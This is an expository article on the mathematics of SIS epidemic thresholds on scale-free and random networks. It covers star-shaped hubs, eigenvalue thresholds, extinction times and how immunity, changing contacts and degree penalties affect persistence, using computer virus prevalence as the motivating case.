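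The result also fits the observation that most new viruses fail. In the SIS model with the per-link rule, the chance that an infection starting on one random node is still alive after a given time equals the expected prevalence at that time if every node starts infected. Can's proof uses this property, known as self-duality. If a virus can persist at a prevalence of one in 1,000, then only about one in 1,000 releases on a random machine would lead to a lasting infection.

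In the preprint, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that their picture "fits perfectly" with the data on computer viruses. In the published letter, they wrote that it "qualitatively fits" the data and "could solve" the problem of low prevalence. The weaker wording is more accurate because they never measured λ for any virus, so they could not check whether the formula gives the right prevalence.

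The formula also doesn't explain why λ should be so small for every virus. Prevalence depends exponentially on λ, so modest differences in infectiousness produce very large differences in prevalence. With m = 3, a virus infects about one machine in nine million at λ = 0.02, one in 1,000 at λ = 0.044, 6.5 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 37 per cent at λ = 0.25. The differences between viruses that White pointed to could easily change λ by a factor of two or more, and nothing in the model keeps it below 0.044.

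The exact results reduce this problem, since a cube or a square is much less sensitive to λ than an exponential. But λ must still be low for all viruses. At γ = 2.5 and an average degree of 6, a prevalence of one in 1,000 requires a λ of about 0.006, less than a twentieth of the threshold on a network where every node has six links. λ no longer has to be just above a threshold, but the explanation for why no virus spreads more easily must still come from outside the model.

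## Why highly connected nodes keep an infection alive

On a fixed network, a hub can be reinfected by neighbours it infected, which mean-field theory leaves out. Mathematicians have shown that this reinfection removes the epidemic threshold even on some networks where mean-field theory predicts one.

### A hub and its neighbours

A hub and its k neighbours form a star if the neighbours have no other links. While the hub is infected, it infects each healthy neighbour at rate λ, and each infected neighbour recovers at rate 1. After a while, a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the neighbours is infected, or about λk machines when λ is small. If the hub then recovers, each of these machines can reinfect it at rate λ, giving a combined rate of about λ²k.

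At λ = 0.05, a single infected neighbour has only a 1 in 21 chance of reinfecting the hub before it recovers. But a hub with 10,000 neighbours has nearly 500 infected ones, and their combined rate is about 25, so the hub typically stays healthy for only 1/25 of an average infection time. The infection leaves the star only if every infected neighbour recovers without reinfecting the hub. For small λ, the chance of that is roughly e^(−λ²k) each time the hub recovers. At λ = 0.05, it works out as follows:

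| Neighbours k | Infected neighbours | λ²k | Chance that none reinfects the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 1 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 95 | 5 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 476 | 25 | about 1 in 10 billion |

In a hub with 400 neighbours, the infection usually dies out after a few exchanges with them. Every additional 2,000 neighbours make extinction about a hundred times less likely, so the survival time grows exponentially with λ²k, where λ is the infection rate and k is the number of neighbours. If λ is half as large, the hub needs four times as many neighbours to sustain the infection equally well.

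Berger, Borgs and colleagues (2005) proved in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet* that a large star very probably stays infected for at least e^(Cλ²k), where C is a constant. The proven lower bounds are much weaker than the estimates in the table. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) use the exponent λ²k/10 in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, so for λ²k = 25 the bound is only 12 average infection times.

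### One over the largest eigenvalue

The star is a special case of a threshold formula for any network. Write the links as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share a link and a 0 otherwise. Let ρ_i be the probability that node i is infected. While infections are rare,

dρ_i/dt = −ρ_i + λ Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

This equation keeps each node's actual neighbours. Multiplying by A replaces the value at each node with the sum of its neighbours' values. For certain patterns of values, called eigenvectors, this multiplies every value by the same number Λ, the eigenvalue. An infection with such a pattern grows at rate λΛ − 1. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, Λ₁, grows fastest and soon dominates, which gives the threshold

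λc = 1/Λ₁.

In a star whose hub has k neighbours, the hub can have the value √k and each neighbour the value 1. The hub's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values, k, and each neighbour's new value is the hub's old value, √k. Both are √k times the old values, so Λ₁ = √k and the threshold is 1/√k, the point where λ²k = 1. The square root appears because the infection multiplies by λ²k over two steps, from the hub to its neighbours and back. In the ring of eight computers, every node can have the value 1, and Λ₁ is 2, the same as the average degree. In the office with the server, Λ₁ is about 2.84, which gives a threshold of 0.35 instead of the mean-field 0.26.

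*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits the threshold formula, 1/Λ₁, to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti, Wang and Faloutsos, and *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still uses it to define a network's threshold. But the formula treats the states of linked nodes as independent, so it gives only a lower bound on the true threshold. An infection dies out quickly if λ is below 1/Λ₁, but doesn't necessarily persist if λ is above it.

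In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras applied the formula to networks with power-law degrees. On a large random network with largest degree K, Λ₁ is roughly the larger of √K and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows as K^(3−γ), so it exceeds √K when γ is below 2.5, and the mean-field threshold is then correct. Above 2.5, √K is larger, and it comes from the star formed by the largest hub and its neighbors. For γ = 3.5 and a smallest degree of 3, the largest hub in a network of a million nodes has about 750 links, and the threshold 1/Λ₁ is about 0.036. For a billion nodes it is 0.009. The mean-field threshold is 0.11 in both cases.

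Simulations of the SIS model on networks with γ = 3.5 suggest that a hub can keep infecting the rest of the network even when λ is below the mean-field threshold, which was 0.138 for these networks. Once the largest degree exceeded 1/λ², the number of infected nodes grew in proportion to the network's size. On an isolated star, it grew only in proportion to the hub's degree.

### Proofs that the threshold is zero

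Berger and colleagues were the first to prove rigorously that the threshold is zero on networks grown by preferential attachment. They traced the infection from its starting node to a node with degree well above 1/λ², then through a chain of successively older and larger hubs.

An infection's chance of lasting depends heavily on where it starts. From a typical node, the chance is λ raised to a power that increases as λ shrinks, because the nearest large enough hub is then further away. Averaged over all starting nodes, the chance is much higher and falls only as a fixed power of λ. The difference comes from nodes at or near hubs, which make up at most order λ² of the total. Even a weak virus would therefore probably last if it started at a big hub.

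Preferential attachment in its basic form gives γ = 3, where mean-field theory also predicts a zero threshold. For γ above 3, the theory predicts a positive threshold. Chatterjee and Durrett wrote that physicists "seem to regard this as an established fact", but they proved that the threshold is zero for every γ above 3 on random networks in which every node has at least three links.

A single star eventually loses its infection, so the proof needs many stars that can reinfect one another. Suppose two hubs with 10,000 neighbours each are three links apart and λ is 0.05. An infected hub infects the first node on the path at rate λ, and each of the two nodes between the hubs has probability λ/(1 + λ) of passing the infection on before it recovers. Even if there is only one path, the infection therefore travels from one hub to the other about once every 8,800 average infection times. By the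 estimate in the table, each hub holds its infection for billions of average infection times, so if one loses it, the other has ample time to reinfect it.

Chatterjee and Durrett used hubs whose degree is at least a small power of the number of nodes. The distance between any two nodes in their networks is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the time the infection takes to pass between hubs grows only as a power of that number. The time a hub holds the infection grows much faster. They proved that more than three-quarters of the hubs stay infected together for an extremely long time, and that a fixed share of all nodes is infected during that time.

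Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*, determined exactly when the epidemic threshold is zero for random networks whose degree distribution has a finite second moment and that have a connected part containing a fixed share of the nodes. The threshold is positive if the degree distribution has an exponential tail, meaning that the share of nodes with degree above k falls at least as fast as e^(−ck) for some positive c. If the tail is heavier than every exponential, the threshold is zero.

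This follows from comparing how long a hub stays infected with how long the infection takes to reach another hub. On a random network, the distance to the nearest hub of degree k grows roughly as the logarithm of how rare such hubs are. If hubs become exponentially rarer as k increases, that distance is proportional to k. The time to reach another hub is then exponential in k, as is the time a hub stays infected, and when λ is small the time to reach another hub is longer. If the degree distribution has a heavier tail, the distance grows more slowly than k, so at any λ, sufficiently large hubs stay infected long enough to infect one another.

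The theorem corrects a claim in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, that the threshold vanishes on any network whose largest degree grows without limit. If links connect nodes purely at random, the largest degree grows very slowly and 1/Λ₁ tends to zero, but the true threshold stays positive because the degree distribution has an exponential tail. The theorem also shows that a zero threshold doesn't require a power law. A lognormal distribution, for example, also gives a zero threshold, because its tail is heavier than any exponential. So evidence that a real network isn't scale-free doesn't establish that it has a threshold.

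### Does the infection stay at the hubs?

Several physicists doubted that activity around hubs amounts to an epidemic. Ferreira and colleagues illustrated the problem with a random network in which one node had 100 links and every other node had six. The infection could linger around the hub without spreading widely when the infection rate was below the epidemic threshold for the rest of the network.

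In *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks* (2012), Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues examined the eigenvector of Λ₁. On large random power-law networks with γ above 2.5, nearly all its weight lies on the largest hub and the nodes around it. Just above 1/Λ₁, the equations therefore predict infection at a handful of nodes, a vanishing share of a large network. In one network of 100,000 nodes with γ = 4, the eigenvectors of the two largest eigenvalues were concentrated on hubs with 323 and 254 links, while that of the third, 15.3, was spread across the network. The equations would then put the start of a widespread epidemic near λ = 0.065, compared with 0.054 for activity at the largest hub.

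Goltsev and colleagues also calculated Λ₁ for a map of 192,244 internet routers. It was 109.5, whereas a star the size of the busiest router, which had 1,071 links, has a Λ₁ of only 33. Groups of well-connected routers that link to one another probably explain the difference. Goltsev and colleagues classed the pattern of infection as spread out, but by their measure of concentration it is equivalent to one spread evenly over about 100 routers, or 0.05 per cent of the network. A weak infection could therefore persist while leaving nearly all the routers healthy.

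Lee, Shim and Noh (2012), in *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks*, objected that even the activity at the hubs is temporary. By chance, all the infected nodes around a hub eventually recover, and if no other hub is close enough to reinfect it, it stays healthy. Smaller hubs lose the infection before larger ones, so the prevalence declines very slowly. They argued that the threshold is zero only if the large hubs link directly to one another. They simulated a power-law network with γ of about 3.6, built so that hubs move further apart as it grows, and estimated its threshold at 0.65.

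In *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013) replied that hubs can reinfect one another through chains of ordinary nodes. On a random network, distances grow only logarithmically with size, so the infection around the largest hubs lasts long enough to reach other hubs. In the artificial network, distances grow as a power of its size and faster than the largest degree, so the infection around a hub dies out before it can reach another. Both sides could therefore be right about their own examples.

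The argument continued over how many nodes would be infected. Lee, Shim and Noh (2013), in *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"*, calculated that reinfection over long distances sustains the infection only in hubs whose degree exceeds a multiple of ln N, where N is the number of nodes. Their bound on prevalence tends to zero in proportion to (ln N)^(−(γ−2)) as N grows. Boguñá and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Lee et al. comment*, pointed out that the nodes along the paths between hubs also catch the infection and make up a fixed share of the network. In their simulations with γ = 4, prevalence stayed constant as the network grew, provided λ was above their predicted threshold.

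Even if Lee and colleagues' bound were the actual prevalence, growing the network from a million nodes to a billion would reduce it by less than half at γ = 3.5, which would matter little in practice. Chatterjee and Durrett's theorem had already established a fixed prevalence on random power-law networks with γ above 3. Researchers still had to explain why the physicists' approximations disagreed.

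*Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2019) uses a construction by Ménard and Singh in which each hub has a range that increases with its degree. Two hubs merge into a cluster if each is within the other's range. The cluster has a larger range than either hub, so it can merge with others further away. The relevant distance is from a hub to the nearest comparable hub, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. With γ = 3.5 and a minimum degree of 3, the paper's formula gives an average distance of fewer than three links between a hub of degree 3,000 and the nearest comparable hub. Lee and colleagues' bound instead used the average distance between hubs, which increases with ln N.

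In this account, a finite network with γ above 3 has a threshold between 1/Λ₁ and the mean-field value. Between 1/Λ₁ and the actual threshold, separate hubs hold the infection for a while and lose it one by one. Above the threshold, the hubs keep one another infected. As the network grows, the threshold falls more slowly than 1/√K. For γ = 3.5, giving the largest hub 100 times as many links lowers the threshold by a factor of about five, instead of the ten implied by 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic corrections. This agrees with simulations of up to 100 million nodes. The behaviour proved for infinite networks would appear only in networks of far more than a billion nodes, so the exact powers of λ predict prevalence poorly on real networks with γ above 3.

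The arrangement of links around hubs also affects the epidemic threshold. *Impacts of bridging nodes on the epidemic activation mechanisms* (2025) compares networks in which many bridging nodes each link two hubs with networks in which each bridging node is split into two nodes with one link each. The hubs have the same degrees in both, but the SIS threshold is lower with the bridging nodes intact. A formula based only on the degree distribution can't account for this difference.

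When the exponent γ is below 3, large hubs link directly to one another, and all sides agreed that the threshold vanishes. The dispute therefore does not affect the original explanation of why computer viruses persist, if their contact network has an exponent near the 2.5 that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani gave for the internet.

### When a hub can't catch the infection again

In the SIR model, a hub that recovers cannot be reinfected by its neighbours, so it has only one infectious period. Chatterjee and Durrett note that the SIR threshold on random power-law networks is zero for γ up to 3 and positive for larger γ, as mean-field theory predicts. In Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's 2010 simulations with γ = 4.5, the SIR threshold stayed near 0.31 as the network grew, although 1/Λ₁ was between 0.06 and 0.11.

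*Vanishing bond-percolation threshold implies vanishing contact-process threshold* (Jahnel, Lüchtrath and Mönch, 2026) gives an example in which hubs form an infinite row, and the kth hub is joined to the next by k separate paths, each with one node in the middle. At any λ, an SIR infection that starts at the first hub eventually dies out. The probability that the kth hub recovers before infecting any node on the way to the next hub is 1/(1 + λk). For λ = 0.05, this is only 2 per cent at the thousandth hub, but the probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so some hub is certain to recover without passing the infection on. An SIS infection can survive on the same network at any positive λ, because a hub that recovers can be reinfected and have another chance to pass the infection on.

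In *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018) kept the SIS model's recovery without immunity but prevented a node from catching the infection back from a neighbour it had infected until some other neighbour had reinfected it. With γ = 3.2, the infection then died out at every λ they tried. This supports the star mechanism, but the rule removes more than the effect of hubs, because it also prevents persistence at very high λ, where an ordinary SIS infection doesn't need hubs to persist.

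Computers often fall between the two models, with protection that works until a new variant of the virus appears. Temporary immunity makes it harder for a single star to sustain the infection, because the hub may still be immune while its neighbours recover. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (2026) proves that the threshold still vanishes for γ above 3, contrary to what some physicists had conjectured. Enough other hubs remain infected or susceptible to carry the infection until the immune ones lose their protection. By contrast, *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (2026) finds that when nodes repeatedly disconnect, the exchange between a hub and its neighbours breaks down.

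The exchange also needs two-way links. If a hub infects its neighbours at rate λ₁ and they infect it at rate λ₂, the combined rate of reinfection is about λ₁λ₂k, which is zero if the infection can't travel back. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (Müller and Metz, 2025) studies random networks with one-way links, using equations that track each node's actual neighbours. The threshold it derives is one over the average degree, whatever the degree distribution. IBM's first virus model also had one-way links. A distributor that sends disks to 10,000 customers and never runs one of theirs could start a large outbreak, but its customers couldn't reinfect it.

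## How long an infection lasts in a finite network

The proofs that the epidemic threshold is zero apply to networks that grow without limit. On a network of fixed size, an SIS infection eventually dies out at every value of λ, so a threshold can only mark a change in how long the infection lasts.

An infection in a finite network is certain to die out because in any unit of time there is some chance that every infected node recovers and no link transmits. For a network with N nodes and L links, *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (2018) gives a lower bound of e^(−N−2λL) on this chance, so the average lifetime is at most e^(N+2λL). If each node has six links and λ = 0.05, this upper limit is e^(1.3N), which exceeds 10^56 average infection times for a network of only 100 nodes.

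*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* therefore defines the threshold of a finite network by how the infection's lifetime grows with N. Below the threshold, the lifetime grows as ln N. Above it, the lifetime grows as e^(N^α) for some positive α. A family of networks has no threshold if, for any λ above zero, the lifetime grows as e^(N^α) once the networks are large enough.

### One condition for a short life, another for a long one

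Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved a condition for each kind of lifetime. The first uses Λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the network. If λΛ₁ is below 1, the average lifetime is at most

(ln N + 1)/(1 − λΛ₁).

The proof compares the infection with a simpler process in which a node can carry several infections at once, each spreading and recovering independently. The simpler process never has fewer infections than the real one, and its expected size shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − λΛ₁. With six links per node and λ = 0.1, the bound is 37 times the average duration of a node's infection for a million nodes, and 54 times for a billion. If a node stays infected for five days on average, the bound for a million nodes is about six months.

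The second condition depends on how well every small group of nodes connects to the rest of the network. For each group of at most m nodes, the measure is the number of links leading out of the group divided by the number of nodes in it. The isoperimetric constant, η_m, is the smallest such ratio. Whenever m or fewer nodes are infected, new infections occur at a rate of at least λη_m per infected node, and recoveries at a rate of 1. If λη_m is above 1, the number of infected nodes tends to climb back towards m, whichever nodes are infected.

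The infection dies out only if, by chance, recoveries outnumber new infections for long enough to leave no node infected. With λη_m = 1.25 and m = 100, the chance that the number of infected nodes falls from 100 to zero before it returns to 100 is at most about one in 20 billion. With m = 200, the corresponding bound is about one in 10^20. The lifetime therefore grows exponentially with m, and on a well-connected network m can be a fixed share of all nodes.

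If every machine links to every other, the two conditions nearly meet at λ = 1/N, as Massoulié (2021) shows in *Susceptible-Infective and SIS Epidemic propagation models*. The table gives average lifetimes on such a network when every machine starts infected, in units of the average infection time. The R = 0.6 column gives the bound above, and the R = 1.5 column gives a standard approximation that grows as e^(N(ln R − 1 + 1/R)).

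| Machines | R = 0.6 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 14 | 2,000 |
| 200 | at most 16 | 2 million |
| 1,000 | at most 20 | 10^31 |

If each infection lasts five days, the 200 machines stay infected for about 27,000 years.

The conditions also nearly meet on a hypercube, a network of 2^d nodes with d links each, which Ganesh and colleagues chose because some file-sharing systems resemble it. Its threshold is close to 1/d, which is 0.05 for about a million nodes (d = 20). The threshold tends to zero as the network grows, although all nodes have the same degree. So a vanishing threshold doesn't require hubs if ordinary nodes keep gaining links.

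On power-law networks, the general conditions leave a wide gap between the values of λ that guarantee a short-lived infection and those that guarantee a long-lived one. Ganesh and colleagues narrowed this gap with separate arguments. When the degree exponent γ is between 2 and 2.5, the two bounds on λ differ only by a constant factor. When γ is above 2.5, the infection is certain to be short-lived if λ is below 1/√K, where K is the largest degree, and long-lived if λ exceeds 1/√K by a factor of K^a for any fixed a > 0.

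### Exponential lifetimes on power-law networks

For preferential attachment networks, Berger and colleagues gave a lower bound of e^(c√N) on the infection's lifetime, where the constant c depends on λ. The largest hub in such a network has a degree proportional to √N, so it and its neighbours could sustain the infection alone for roughly this long. For γ above 3, Chatterjee and Durrett raised the bound to e^(N^(1−ε)) for any positive ε by using many hubs that reinfect one another.

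Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues (2012) removed the ε in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs*. For any λ above zero, an infection that starts on every node of a large random power-law network very probably lasts at least e^(cN). No proof can improve on this form, because the upper limit e^(N+2λL) is also exponential in N when the average degree is fixed.

Their argument begins with a network that has no loops, divided into two large parts joined by a single link. If the infection disappears from one part while the other is still infected, it soon returns across the link. It ends for good only if both parts are clear at nearly the same time, so the lifetime of the whole is at least roughly the product of the lifetimes of the parts. Doubling the size of a network therefore roughly squares the lifetime, as happens between 100 and 200 machines in the table.

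This first argument works only for strong infections, with λ above about 1.65, the threshold for survival on an infinite line of nodes. To extend it to weak infections on power-law networks, Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues treated each large hub and its surroundings as one node of a coarser network. A weak infection lasts long enough around a hub to spread to other hubs nearby, so the coarser network behaves as if its infection rate were high.

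Schapira and Valesin (2015) proved in *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs* that above the value of λ needed for an infection to survive on a line, its lifetime is nearly exponential in N on every connected network. Hubs matter for infections below that value.

The theorems don't give a value for c. They apply once a network is large enough for the λ in question, without specifying how large, so they can't settle whether a weak virus would last on a network of a million machines.

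### Thresholds at realistic sizes

*Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* estimates the necessary size from the mean-field threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, by stopping the degree distribution at the largest degree K. With preferential attachment, K is about m√N, where m is the number of links each new node makes. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is then about m ln(K/m), or (m/2) ln N, which gives

λc ≈ 2/(m ln N).

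A logarithm grows so slowly that this threshold is not very small on any network that could exist. The table compares it, for m = 3, with 1/√K, the threshold for the largest hub and its neighbours on their own.

| Nodes N | 2/(m ln N) | Largest degree K | 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.072 | 300 | 0.058 |
| 1 million | 0.048 | 3,000 | 0.018 |
| 1 billion | 0.032 | 95,000 | 0.003 |

In a scale-free network of a billion nodes, the mean-field threshold is about a fifth of the 0.167 for a network where every node has six links, but still well above zero.

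On a fixed network with a billion nodes, the mean-field figure is too high. At λ = 0.02, the largest hub has λ²K = 38, and by the estimate for an isolated star it could hold the infection for about e^38 average infection times. With a million nodes, λ²K is 1.2, and the hub would lose the infection quickly. The reinfection of hubs therefore matters much more on very large networks than on small ones.

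The threshold falls much faster when γ is 2.5. The same method gives λc = 1/√(mK), which is about 0.006 for degrees from 3 to 10,000. The threshold would be 0.11 if every node had the average degree of nine. A preferential-attachment network with the same smallest and largest degrees has a threshold of 0.041, but it would need about 11 million nodes to produce a hub with 10,000 links, compared with about 190,000 nodes at γ = 2.5.

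That last figure assumes that the largest degree grows as N^(1/(γ−1)), but *Cut-offs and finite size effects in scale-free networks* argues that for γ below 3 it often grows more slowly. The earlier example with γ = 2.5 and a million nodes had a hub with 20,000 links. If links were random, two hubs of that size would have 67 links between them on average, but two nodes normally have at most one. Keeping that average at one or less limits the largest degree to about 2,400 and raises the threshold from 0.005 to 0.014.

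Networks of the same size and exponent can also have different thresholds, because the largest degree varies by chance. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* reports that in simulations with γ = 4.5, a million nodes and λ = 0.1, activity depended visibly on the degree of the largest hub. For γ above 3, the variation in the largest degree is as large as its average and doesn't shrink as networks grow.

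Finite size weakens the explanation for rare but persistent viruses. In an infinite network with γ = 2.5 and a smallest degree of 3, mean-field theory gives a prevalence of one in 1,000 at a λ of about 0.004. If no node has more than 10,000 links, an infection with that λ dies out. With this limit, the same equations give a prevalence that rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 as λ goes from 0.0060 to 0.0075. Viruses within this range of prevalence can therefore differ in infectiousness by only 25 per cent, compared with a factor of three in the infinite network. Much larger hubs would remove this problem, so the explanation depends on the size of the largest hubs in the actual contact network, which is hard to infer from the exponent alone.

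### When the predicted level is below one machine

The 2001 formula for prevalence, ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(mλ)), is positive for every λ above zero, but a network can't have a fraction of a machine infected. With m = 3 and λ = 0.02, the formula predicts about 116 infected machines in a network of a billion but only 0.12 in a network of a million. An SIS infection can't restart once no machines are infected, so a prediction of 0.12 means the infection is extinct.

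The predicted number of infected machines falls below one when λ is less than 1/(m ln 2N), or 0.023 for a million machines. But the mean-field threshold for that network is about twice as high, at 0.048, where the formula still predicts 2√N infected machines, or 2,000 in a million.

The discrepancy arises because the formula averages over degrees up to infinity. When λ equals 2/(m ln N), a node needs about m√N links to be infected half the time, which is the degree of the largest hub in the network. At any smaller λ, the formula relies on hubs larger than any in the network. A prediction of less than one infected machine therefore reliably indicates that the infection will die out, but on a small network it may also die out when the formula predicts hundreds of infected machines.

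### Taking hold, becoming common and lasting

A new infection usually fails to take hold, even on a network with no epidemic threshold, although people often use "no threshold" to mean that any infection will spread. Whether an infection takes hold, how common it becomes and how long it lasts are separate questions.

Self-duality equates the average chance that an infection takes hold with the prevalence. It also applies to each node separately, and Mountford and colleagues use it in this form in their 2011 paper on prevalence. The chance that an infection starting at a given node survives to a given time equals the chance that the node would be infected at that time if every node had started infected. This is because a chain of transmissions from one node to another is as likely as the same chain in reverse, as long as links transmit equally well in both directions.

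The mean-field figures for preferential attachment at λ = 0.05 therefore also give the chance that a new infection takes hold. An infection that starts at a node with three links takes hold about once in 800 attempts, and one that starts at a node with 10,000 links about four times in five, so hundreds of failed releases don't show that the next one will fail.

The equality fails when links are one-way, because a distributor that only sends disks can start an infection but cannot catch one from its customers.

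An infection's lifetime can't be determined from its prevalence or its chance of taking hold. Two networks of different sizes can have the same prevalence at a given λ and the same chance that an infection released at an ordinary node takes hold. Above the threshold, the infection nevertheless lasts longer in the larger network, by a factor exponential in the number of extra nodes.

The average lifetime of an infection can mislead because it combines many short outbreaks with a few extremely long ones. Ganesh and colleagues note that when only a few of a star's outer nodes are infected at first, nearly all infections die out quickly, but the rare exceptions last so long that the average is still exponential. In the earlier star with 10,000 neighbours and λ = 0.05, an infection that starts at one neighbour ends after about one average infection time in 95 per cent of cases, and in most of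 the others it lasts for billions of infection times. The average lifetime is hundreds of millions of infection times, which is not close to either outcome.

Once an infection is established, its age does not help predict how much longer it will last. Schapira and Valesin proved that on large networks the lifetime divided by its average follows an exponential distribution, for infections above the strength needed to survive on a line. An established infection is therefore as likely to end in the next month after ten years as after one. Prevalence can't be used to predict the end long in advance either, because it fluctuates around a steady level until an unusual run of recoveries brings it to zero.

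### The simulated survival curves

An exponential distribution of lifetimes resembles the survival curves that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found for real virus strains, which had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months. In their 2001 letter, they compared those curves with simulated infections on networks grown by preferential attachment, at λ = 0.065 and with 6,250 to 500,000 nodes. The fraction of simulated infections still alive dropped sharply and then declined exponentially, more slowly on larger networks. They suggested that viruses might survive longer as the internet expanded.

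In a companion paper, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found an exponential decline for infections below the threshold on a network without large hubs. The characteristic lifetime was close to the predicted 1/[⟨k⟩(λc − λ)]. For λ 0.005 below the threshold, that is about 33 time steps, and the curves were the same for 300,000, one million and three million nodes. Lifetimes depended on network size only on the scale-free network. The virus records can't show such a dependence because they come from one population of computers over four years.

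In the simulations on scale-free networks, λ was also close to each network's threshold. The formula 2/(m ln N) gives thresholds of 0.076 for 6,250 nodes, 0.071 for 12,500, 0.066 for 25,000 and 0.051 for 500,000, so by this estimate λ = 0.065 was too low for an infection to persist on the three smaller networks. The formula treats degrees as continuous. Summing over whole-number degrees lowers the thresholds by 15 to 20 per cent, which would put λ almost exactly at the threshold for the smallest network and slightly above it for the next two. The companion paper calls the runs "subcritical" (below the threshold), but Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani label the same plot "supercritical" in a later chapter.

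Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani note that lifetimes on large networks become "virtually infinite" well above the threshold. If a computer virus stayed on a machine for a month on average, a strain with a lifetime of 14 months would last only 14 average infection times. In the fully connected network with R = 1.5, an infection lasts 2,000 average infection times even with only 100 machines. On a network of millions, chance extinction could end strains within 14 months only if their λ were very close to the finite-size threshold, and the scale-free model was meant to remove the need for that kind of coincidence. Changes in operating systems are a more likely cause of the strains' disappearance.

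## What brings the threshold back

A weak infection can persist on a fixed scale-free network because hubs infect their neighbours and then catch the infection back from them. If the degree exponent γ is below 3, it can also persist because hubs infect one another directly. A change to the model restores the epidemic threshold only if it blocks both routes, but several realistic changes block only the first.

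### Lasting immunity

With lasting immunity, as in the SIR model, the threshold is positive only for γ above 3. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, give the condition for a large outbreak. Let q be the probability that an infected node transmits along a given link before it recovers. A node at the end of a random link has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average, and all but one of them lead onwards. The average number of onward infections is therefore q(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, which reaches 1 at

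q_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

With γ = 3.5 and a smallest degree of 3, ⟨k⟩ is 5 and ⟨k²⟩ is 45, so q_c is 0.125. When γ is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit as the network grows, and q_c falls to zero.

The outbreaks in that range can be small. According to *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, the share of nodes ever infected falls as λ^(1/(3−γ)) for γ between 2 and 3, and exponentially in 1/λ at γ = 3. These are the same forms as the mean-field prevalence of an SIS infection. Lasting immunity therefore doesn't stop a weak infection from reaching a fixed share of such a network before it dies out.

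### Contacts that change

A hub's neighbours can reinfect it only if they stay linked to it for long enough. *The contact process on dynamical scale-free networks* (Jacob, Linker and Mörters, 2022) studies networks whose links change while the infection spreads. Its model redraws each possible link of a node with degree k at a rate of about k^η, with a probability that preserves the degree distribution. At η = 0, contacts change about as fast as nodes recover. At higher values, hubs change their contacts faster than ordinary nodes do.

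A rough version of the star argument shows how fast the change must be. An infected hub infects neighbours at a combined rate of about λk but stays linked to each for a time of only about k^(−η), so at any moment it has about λk^(1−η) infected neighbours. When the hub recovers, each of them can reinfect it at rate λ until their link disappears, after another k^(−η) or so. The expected number of reinfections is about

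λ²k^(1−2η),

which grows with the hub's degree only if η is below 1/2. For a hub with 10,000 neighbours and λ = 0.05, it is 25 at η = 0, 0.25 at η = 1/4 and 0.0025 at η = 1/2. In the last case, the hub keeps each contact for about a hundredth of an average infection time.

Jacob and colleagues proved that η = 1/2 is the dividing line, but only for γ above 3. When γ is above 3 and η is at least 1/2, a sufficiently weak infection dies out within a power of ln N, where N is the number of nodes. If η is below 1/2 or γ is below 3, an infection lasts for a time exponential in N at any positive λ. Rapid change does not restore the threshold for γ below 3 because it makes the network behave as in mean-field theory, which already gives a zero threshold in that range. The threshold also stays at zero for every γ and η on one type of network, in which a large share of hubs' links go to other hubs.

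A hub that replaces all its contacts at once loses all its infected neighbours. *Metastability of the contact process on fast evolving scale-free networks* (2018) finds that this can produce fast extinction on some random power-law networks even when η is below 1/2, though on preferential-attachment networks it still requires η above 1/2.

### Hubs that can't use all their links

A hub may have 10,000 links but lack the time or bandwidth to use them all at the full rate. In *Degree-penalized contact processes*, Bartha, Komjáthy and Valesin (2023) divide the infection rate λ across each link by d^μ, where d is the larger of the two nodes' degrees. The ordinary SIS model has μ = 0. At μ = 1, a node infects others at a total rate of at most λ, however many neighbours it has.

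With this penalty, an infected hub keeps about λk^(1−μ) of its neighbours infected, and each can reinfect it at rate λk^(−μ). The combined rate is λ²k^(1−2μ), so hubs stop sustaining the infection once μ reaches 1/2. Even a smaller penalty has a large effect. With λ = 0.05 and no penalty, a hub with 10,000 neighbours has a reinfection rate of 25. With μ = 1/4, it would need 100 million neighbours to reach the same rate.

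Hubs can also spread the infection without being reinfected by the nodes they infect. If the node at the end of a random link has k links, it infects up to about λk^(1−μ) others, which averages to λ⟨k^(2−μ)⟩/⟨k⟩. For a power law, this average grows without limit if γ is below 3 − μ. Bartha and colleagues proved results that agree with both calculations for large random power-law networks. In the table, "long" means a time exponential in N at any positive λ, and "short" means at most a power of N when λ is small enough.

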